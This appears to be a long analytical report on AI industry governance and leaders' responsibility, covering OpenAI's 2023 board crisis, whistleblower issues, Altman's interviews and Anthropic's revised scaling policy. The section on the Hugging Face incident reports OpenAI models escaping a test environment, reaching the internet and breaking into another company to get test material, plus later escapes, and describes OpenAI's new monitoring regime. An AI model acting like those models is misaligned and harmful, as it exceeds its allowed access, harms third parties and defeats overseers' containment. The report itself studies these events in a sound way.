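OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can do, benefits all humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money, but the non-profit's board still governed the whole organization. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the company's charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, and directors usually owe it to the company and its shareholders.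 OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out, and Microsoft had no board seat despite having committed about $13 billion.

### Five days in November

The board had shrunk from nine members to six in about a year. The six were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority required four votes, and Brockman was Altman's ally, so the independent directors could not act without Sutskever.

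Much of what is known about Sutskever's part comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused its leaders of abandoning the mission he had funded. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

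On Friday 17 November, the four directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more departures, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Altman says he accepted the decision quickly and began planning a new research effort. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he recalls learning only that evening that his executives meant to fight the decision.

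By Altman's account, two directors called him on Saturday morning to discuss his return. The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but thought it definitely false at the time. The directors also held brief talks that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, and it did not go ahead because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

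Every few hours on Sunday, Altman expected to reach a deal, but the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. In texts from that night, which The Verge (2026) published from the court record, Murati told Altman that matters looked "directionally very bad" and that the directors had explained all their reasons to her. Altman offered to walk away if that would help. He and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already told D'Angelo that they needed to prepare a "plan b". Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

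On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign. The signatories warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which they said had promised every OpenAI employee a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted participating in the board's actions and had never intended to harm OpenAI. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had signed to try to save the company from destruction (Fortune, 2026).

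The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday. Altman returned without a board seat, which he regained in March 2024. D'Angelo stayed as a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman told Fridman that the old directors had suggested Summers, and that nobody had time for a rigorous selection because the choice was made "on the battlefield".

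### How far it was a dispute over safety

The directors said in their statement that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities, but they gave no example of dishonesty and named no dangerous model. Shear wrote that week that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Still, Musk asked publicly what had scared Sutskever enough to make him want to fire Altman, according to Fortune (2023), and a rumour spread that Sutskever had seen AGI. Altman denied the rumour to Fridman, though he added that Sutskever took safety very seriously.

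Under oath, the people involved have mostly described a problem of trust. Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She also testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and that this did not surprise her (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Reuters reported that Sutskever confirmed accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Asked whether Altman had been truthful with her, Murati paused for a long time and answered "not always", according to a reporter's account in Futurism.

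Some of the complaints did concern safety. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever's memo included an accusation that Altman had misled Murati about whether another executive, Jason Kwon, thought the GPT-4 Turbo model needed review by an internal safety board. But Sutskever had heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon. He said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

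A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, that the old board had accurately explained its reasons in public, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, and the new board had been appointed as part of the deal to bring Altman back.

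This evidence suggests that the directors thought they could not oversee a company whose chief executive might mislead them. It does not show that they were trying to stop a dangerous system. Their concern still bears on safety, because part-time directors know little about a model's risks beyond what management tells them. The witnesses also had interests of their own. Sutskever had founded a competing company and still held a stake in OpenAI, and Musk owned a rival. The trial did not settle who was right about Altman. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

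### Why the power to dismiss failed

WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and no court or shareholder overruled them. The directors reversed Altman's removal because OpenAI's employees could leave the company.

Many of those employees stood to lose a great deal of money, because the firing put in doubt a sale of staff shares that OpenAI was arranging at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. This does not prove that money decided the matter. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that Sutskever owned $4 billion in vested shares at the time, and he testified that he had not worried about losing his equity. The independent directors owned no shares, which protected their judgement but also meant that they were imposing a loss on the staff that they did not share.

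Microsoft's offer then removed the usual difficulty of resigning in protest. An engineer who quits alone gives up shares and colleagues while the company carries on. Nadella offered the staff a way to leave together, for a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology. Their threat to leave was effective even against directors who cared only about the mission, because the non-profit would have controlled a nearly empty company while the same people did the same research at an ordinary corporation with no duty to humanity. Toner's reply to the executives makes most sense if the end of OpenAI would also have ended or slowed the dangerous work, which was probably no longer true after Sunday night.

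The directors could have answered the staff with their evidence, but they shared almost none of it. WilmerHale found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. More openness might not have been enough, though. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo and had heard the directors' reasons in person. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a contemporary newsletter report, recorded that she still championed Altman's reinstatement during her days in charge.

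Sutskever was never quite as powerless as Jameton's nurse, since on Friday he had the deciding vote and used it to remove Altman. By Monday he thought the consequences of keeping Altman out would be too severe, so his choice was closer to the one facing Walzer's politician. But that politician would feel guilty about the compromise, while Sutskever publicly regretted having acted against Altman in the first place.

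### Leike's resignation and the price of criticism

In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find, within four years, a way to control AI far more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never received even that amount.

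Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and he later testified that he left because he had a "big new vision" better suited to a new company. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

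Leike's account closely fits Jameton's definition. He believed the research was urgent and, as a nurse might, named his superiors and a shortage of resources as the obstacles. His resignation is only moderate evidence of how strongly he felt, because within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to lead similar work. By the standard of Bengio's 2026 letter, he had not left the frontier companies.

The same week, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned as part of their pay. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Former employees' silence before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content.

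Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had left in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as Quartz quoted him, and he estimated that the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report appeared, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Altman said he had not known about the clause. Kokotajlo had expected to lose the money when he refused, so his refusal is still a costly signal, meaning that someone insincere would probably have signed.

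On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and eleven other current or former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did signed anonymously. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter. It cited risks up to human extinction and asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
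2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff take concerns to the public as well, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The signatories accepted that, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should use it before going public. One of them, William Saunders, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that concerned employees should not have to trust the company to deal with a problem by itself. OpenAI had created an anonymous hotline in March, but a company hotline meets that standard only if it also reaches regulators and an independent body. The four principles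 would have made it harder for a company to keep a danger secret, on the assumption that the public or a government would then act. They would not have given anyone the power to stop a model.

### OpenAI's governance in late 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board, with Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). The announcement came only weeks after the company had dismantled its safety team (Morris, 2024). In September, Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair (Fortune, 2024).

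A larger change followed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the equity and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), directors deciding on safety and security must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

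The power to delay a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. A delay doesn't threaten anyone's job or wipe out anyone's shares, so the staff have little reason to revolt. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that nobody outside knows when or why the committee made the requests. A short delay is also a mild test of the committee's power, and the committee has yet to show publicly that it can block a model on which the company's revenue depends.

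The committee can also stop only what it knows about. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company had taken a week to realise that its models were responsible, though some employees had noticed agents communicating with one another as early as May. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, and it found no public evidence that these part-time directors have dedicated staff. The 2023 directors also depended on management for information.

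The foundation's independence is also limited. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's assessment from October 2026, nine of its eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that he joined because OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they can verify. In Hirschman's terms, Christiano is using voice, and unlike most employees who stay, he has a formal share in the power to halt a release.

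*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates still makes the final decision on whether it is safe enough to release. The safety committee can intervene in that decision. OpenAI is reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the foundation would keep its powers after the sale. Even if it does, a foundation board that wanted to remove Altman would have to persuade employees who own equity and whom several rivals would gladly hire.

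## How Sam Altman describes responsibility for ChatGPT and its successors

Altman regained his authority over what OpenAI releases when he returned as chief executive in 2023, days after his removal. He has since talked about how that authority feels. In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he had not slept well since ChatGPT launched, nearly three years earlier. A year later he told Fortune that "you get used to anything". The following month he told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. In the meantime, OpenAI's own models had broken into another company's computers, and OpenAI had halted part of its training for two weeks.

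### Small decisions and very large numbers

Carlson told Altman that he seemed "totally unbothered" by the weight of his decisions and asked him to describe a moment of torment. Altman replied, "I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched" (The Singju Post, *Transcript*, 2025). Roytburg reported that Altman laughed wryly as he said it (*'I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched'*, 2025), and the Bloomberg columnist Lee thought he was "only half-joking" (*The Many Problems Keeping Sam Altman Awake at Night*, 2025). Because Carlson had practically requested this answer, it is weak evidence of anguish, and what Altman said about the causes of his worry is more useful.

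Altman said he lost the most sleep over "very small decisions" about how a model behaves, because hundreds of millions of people talk to it every day. He worried less about getting the big moral questions wrong, though he acknowledged that OpenAI might. In one trivial example, he had noticed people picking up ChatGPT's rhythm and its frequent use of dashes. Nobody at OpenAI had foreseen this, and he wondered what else might spread the same way.

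OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Altman said that OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers about it, and that Carlson should hold him personally accountable for the result, because he or the board can overrule any of its rules. He also said that making the moral decisions was not his role, and that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because somebody has to decide whose views count and how much weight each gets, and at OpenAI Altman or the board has the final say.

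Altman was troubled that he did not always know what was right, for example when a user's privacy conflicted with that user's safety. In Fourie's terms, this is uncertainty-distress. It is not moral distress in the narrow sense, which requires that something keep a person from doing what they think is right. Altman named no superior, contract or competitor that did so.

### The estimate of 1,500 deaths a week

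When Carlson asked for specifics, Altman chose suicide. About 15,000 people a week take their own lives, he said, and about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT:

15,000 × 10% = 1,500 people a week

"We probably didn't save their lives," he said, and he wondered whether the model could have given better advice or been more proactive.

The starting figure is roughly right. Roytburg cites the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 deaths a year, or about 13,850 a week. A tenth of that is 1,385, so Altman's total was about 8% too high.

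The next step is less secure because it assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. Suicide rates differ by age, sex and country, and ChatGPT users are not a random sample. Altman did qualify the calculation with the words "assuming this is right". He then added that these people had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide, which does not follow from the arithmetic, because the 1,500 would include users who had never raised the subject with it.

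The estimate also cannot show whether ChatGPT made any of these deaths more or less likely. The same calculation would give 1,500 for a brand of toothpaste that a tenth of the world used. Measuring ChatGPT's effect would require comparing similar people who did and did not confide in it, including those who survived. Altman told Carlson that he hears all day about lives ChatGPT has saved, but the calculation does not count those people.

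It does support his point about small decisions. A tenth of 720,000 is 72,000 deaths a year. If a change in the model's replies raised or lowered the risk among its users by 1%, an invented figure, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year, and no one could see the difference in any single conversation. Glover's bandits did harm in the same way when each took one bean from every bowl.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, had recently sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A court in such a case can examine what the model wrote to one person, so it can address cause in a way that the population estimate cannot. Altman called the death a tragedy. He said that ChatGPT repeatedly directs people who talk about suicide to a crisis line, but that OpenAI does not alert the authorities. He thought it would be reasonable to alert them when a young person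 was serious and the company could not reach the parents, though he stressed that this was not yet a final position. He also favoured giving minors and people in a fragile state less freedom in what they could ask.

Later that month OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and can notify them of signs of acute distress. The change fits the worry Altman had described, but OpenAI also had other reasons to make it, since it was facing a lawsuit over a child's death.

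### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, acting without a user, had escaped a closed test, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for developers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more advanced, unreleased model. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the models had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material they needed to complete the test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed autonomous hacks by their own models at around the same time, but those models already had internet access.

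In his first public statement about an OpenAI model's hack of a startup, Altman called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). By September he was calling it OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

A second warning followed on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A model reaches this threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

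### What OpenAI paused in August

On 18 August the company announced that it had slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both events as reasons, along with rapid progress in its internal research. Company representatives told reporters that the measures were not a direct response to the first event, the Hugging Face incident (Сизов, *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*, 2026). But the company said in its statement that it stopped some work immediately after the incident, so the incident was clearly part of the cause.

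The best-known measure was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. OpenAI halted several kinds of work for different lengths of time:

| What OpenAI halted | For how long |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the incident until staff had cleared each workload |
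| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Astra workloads that did not meet new security rules | Until staff had moved them to more secure systems |

OpenAI's two-week slowdown in model training was already over when the public heard about it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company did not answer questions about when the slowdown began.

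OpenAI also now separates risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems, and it requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model is behaving as intended. The biggest change was in monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much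 computing power as the work it monitors.

These measures are better evidence of concern than an interview because they required OpenAI to give something up. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no total. The delay to its products was modest. By 15 September, less than six weeks after the Critical warning, Astra was OpenAI's latest public model, and Fortune credited it with helping to strengthen the company's position at the front of the AI race.

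The pause also weakens leaders' common excuse that competition prevents them from stopping alone. On the day of the announcement, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Competition did not prevent OpenAI from pausing for two weeks. Irving's proposed unilateral pause is more demanding because its purpose is to find out whether rivals will follow, whereas OpenAI paused to repair its own safeguards and planned to resume whatever its rivals did.

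After the repairs, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview with the chief research officer, Mark Chen, reported that the company had also just disclosed another escape onto the public internet, the first since it took preventive measures. Chen said the known breakouts came from one cluster of tests in May and June, under procedures OpenAI had since dropped. He said the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources away from training. By November, OpenAI had concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

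### The safety case and the call for common standards

Between the two pauses, Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless the company could make a credible safety case for it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Altman's version would have to show that people can control and monitor the model and that it acts as they intend. Including training in the condition is important because a rule about releases alone would not have applied to the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face.

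The condition's weak point is the word "credible". Unless the safety committee intervenes, Altman both sets the condition and decides whether a model meets it, and he runs a company whose revenue depends on that decision. To check a safety case, an outsider would need to see it and the test results behind it.

Altman also called for common standards among AI companies for developing, testing, monitoring and aligning models, and for the United States and China to cooperate on safety rules while they compete. Both need the agreement of others, but he can refuse on his own to start a training run that lacks a safety case.

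Governments have so far given him little help. At the end of September, President Trump and technology executives signed an accord on independent assessment and internal controls. In *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, Tangermann (2026) called the accord toothless because it was only "morally binding".

### "Some bad things happening"

In an interview Politico published on 4 October, Brendan Bordelon asked Altman how he differed from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman saw "a lot of daylight" between them and said OpenAI believed "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. He contrasted this with the view that AI is so dangerous that a single laboratory in San Francisco should hold it and decide how to share the benefits,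 which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

Altman said he would not give up broad access to AI even for a guarantee of no major hacks, no misuse and no scams, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with it. Later in the interview, however, he said he did not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including "a serious loss of control to AI". He also agreed with Amodei that companies should slow development of the most advanced models.

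In context, Altman was mainly defending the public's access to a tool that some people will abuse, a common position on cars and the internet. Tangermann took the remark as a request to excuse the industry while its models keep breaking into other people's systems, but he gave too little weight to the exception Altman made for catastrophe.

Altman's distinction works well when a person uses AI to commit a crime and when an AI escapes human control altogether, but the Hugging Face incident falls between these cases. It was a major hack, which is on his list of acceptable harms, but nobody had asked the models to commit it, so it was also a small loss of control. His position depends on how serious a loss of control must be before it counts, which he did not specify.

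It is also unclear what Altman means by not accepting a catastrophic risk. He may think a catastrophic loss of control is less likely than Christiano's 15% within three years, but he can't think the chance is zero, since it is his reason for asking for a slowdown. Anyone who continues to build such systems accepts some chance of disaster, so "I do not accept it" can only mean that the chance must stay below some limit, which Altman did not give.

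### Consistent weighing or habituation

Most of what Altman said in October 2026 was already present in the 2025 Carlson interview, so the interviews are weak evidence that he went from losing sleep over strangers' deaths to making his peace with them. When Carlson asked whether he was comfortable with ChatGPT being used to kill people, Altman said that if he made kitchen knives, he would understand that they would kill some number of people each year. He wanted to "treat our adult users like adults", with limits where the danger to society was too great, such as help with biological weapons.

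The same outlook appears in his other interviews. In August 2026, less than a week after announcing the slowdown, he defended OpenAI's habit of releasing each generation of models quickly and learning from what goes wrong. According to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, he also argued that the world has not ended, that forecasts should take this into account, and that the industry talks too much about risk and too little about benefits. A month later, in Sataua's *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (2026), he accepted that "we won't get every decision right", which is almost what he had told Carlson about the Model Spec.

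On this evidence, Altman has weighed harms against benefits in much the same way throughout, though a consistent method can still be mistaken. The comparison with knives makes his responsibility look smaller than he has said it is, because OpenAI decides how ChatGPT will answer and can change those answers at any time, while a knife maker has no influence over a knife after selling it. Altman's own worry about small decisions depends on this difference. Learning from releases also has a limit, since the Hugging Face incident happened during testing and one of the models had no users yet.

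The alternative reading is habituation, in which a person reacts less and less to something that happens repeatedly, as Epstein and Hamric's numbed clinicians did. "You get used to anything" sounds like habituation. Altman also told Fortune that he had "almost a decade" to prepare for the present moment. His language has changed as well. In 2025 he spoke of people whose lives ChatGPT had failed to save and of what it might have told them, while in October 2026 he spoke of hacks and scams in general.

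However, Carlson had asked about torment, while Politico had asked how OpenAI differed from a rival. In the Fortune headline, "You get used to anything" refers to the burden of leading OpenAI, and a person can get used to a burden without caring less about the people affected, as surgeons must in order to operate. If Altman's concern had faded, OpenAI would probably respond more weakly to each new danger, yet it halted more work in 2026 than it is known to have halted before. These halts are not decisive evidence, because the company's safety framework required it to slow work on Astra and the break-in had embarrassed it in public.

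The evidence better supports the reading that Altman weighs his responsibility consistently than that he has become used to it, but the interviews don't establish how he feels. Habituation would matter most if it changed his decisions, and the clearest sign would be a change in what he considers acceptable. A break-in by escaped models was a wake-up call in July 2026. If OpenAI came to treat a similar incident as routine, that would be much stronger evidence of habituation than any remark about sleep. Altman could make such a change easier to detect by saying in advance which incidents would make him stop training again.

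## Dario Amodei and the decision to build what he fears

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, began his career as a biologist. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to find treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected his own family. He soon concluded that the technology would also bring serious risks, and by 2016 he was researching them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that because he could find no easy answers, he faced the "haunting question" of whether he should be working on AI in the first place. He stayed in the field, ran research at OpenAI, and left to found Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021.

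Someone who asks that question does not yet know what is right, so any distress it caused Amodei was what Fourie calls uncertainty-distress. He also had personal reasons to think that lives would be lost if he stayed out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

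### Why he thinks the size of the risk is open

In January 2026, Amodei described the dangers in a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of him, notes that he worries most about biological weapons. His other fears include huge cyberattacks, swarms of armed drones and a worldwide dictatorship that can watch everyone.

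Amodei thought developers could change the odds of an AI disaster, whereas some people, he writes, imagined that building AI was like rolling dice, with the same chance of disaster whoever threw them. Whether a model helps someone make a weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how well they test them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can inspect its workings, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei concludes that the right choices can make the odds of disaster "very small".

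The first half of this is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish the second. A risk can depend on people's choices and still be large after they have made the best choices they can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic conclusion without arguing for it. He adds that Amodei has to hold it, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if competent and moderately cautious companies can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that he does not believe the field is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

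RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), recalls Amodei repeatedly putting the chance of catastrophe at around 15% to 25%. That range is consistent with "very small" only if Amodei expects that somebody will probably fail to make the right choices. He therefore needs a way to influence companies other than his own.

### How the race to the top works

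Amodei calls his method the "race to the top", meaning that Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, shows that a company can afford it, and lets market pressure push competitors into doing the same. He does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's most detailed example is hiring. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some practice it was known for. When one of them accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a rival that keeps losing them has a selfish reason to change. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever the company is proud of, which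 would lead its rivals to overestimate how much that matters to recruits.

Amodei says customers and journalists sometimes apply the same pressure. Anthropic's published methods for shaping a model's behaviour spread more directly, because any company can adopt them without repeating the research. Anthropic also publishes analyses of its models' risks to help the public oversee the industry, and it lobbies for rules that would bind every AI company. Amodei says it played a key role in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

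Safety frameworks are the best example of rivals following Anthropic. Anthropic released its own in September 2023, and by early 2025 more than 16 companies had committed to producing similar ones. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that other companies had followed within a few months, though he said Anthropic sometimes follows them. The British and South Korean governments had also asked companies for these commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so market pressure was not the only cause.

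Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to pull others upward, but leading also speeds up the whole field. In the earlier risk model, this means that a stronger lead increases both the risk the company removes and the risk it adds. Mowshowitz objects that if Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, its competitors will copy both races, and he considers the "top" that Anthropic has reached so far badly inadequate.

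It therefore matters how much of a lead the strategy needs, and the company has been inconsistent about this. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei says the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully. But after the White House accord on AI that autumn, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included this remark in a list of the company's failings, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei accepted it could have been handled better. Anthropic can give up some speed for safety if second place is good enough, but if it has to be first, it could describe almost any acceleration as a safety measure.

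### The promise Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

The original version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable faster than it could put these safeguards in place, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Under this policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone making a biological weapon.

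Through the policy, Anthropic thus told outsiders in advance what would make it stop. Amodei was proud of how well the company had kept to it, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that "so far, fingers crossed", its commitments had "held up pretty well".

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. The new version separates the safeguards the company will pursue whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances. The company no longer promises to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fall short, but it would consider a delay if it were leading the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

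The company gave several reasons. Its thresholds were blurrier than it had expected, because tests could often neither show that a model was dangerous nor rule it out. It had hoped in 2023 that governments would turn such promises into law, but they mostly had not. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that could keep out the best-resourced states, were probably beyond any single company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors went ahead. When Calvin listed the change among his complaints in October, Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

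Each of these reasons has some force. A company that can't tell whether it has crossed a line will struggle to keep a promise about it, and the world might have gained little if Anthropic had stopped while OpenAI and Google carried on. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to stop is valuable because it binds a company even when stopping would hurt it, and the "flexibility" Amodei wanted is freedom from that constraint. A company that drops the promise because stopping would hurt it gives outsiders less reason to rely on its next one.

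The revision also changed what Anthropic says is right. In 2023 its position was roughly that it should stop if it could not make the technology safe. In 2026 it was closer to saying that everyone should stop if nobody could make it safe, which no company can bring about alone. A leader who makes that change takes on a new constraint even though nothing outside the company has changed. The new belief can still be sincere, but Anthropic partly created its own inability to act. The race to the top could also run in reverse, since companies that copied the original framework may feel entitled to copy the weaker one.

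### The dispute with the Defense Department

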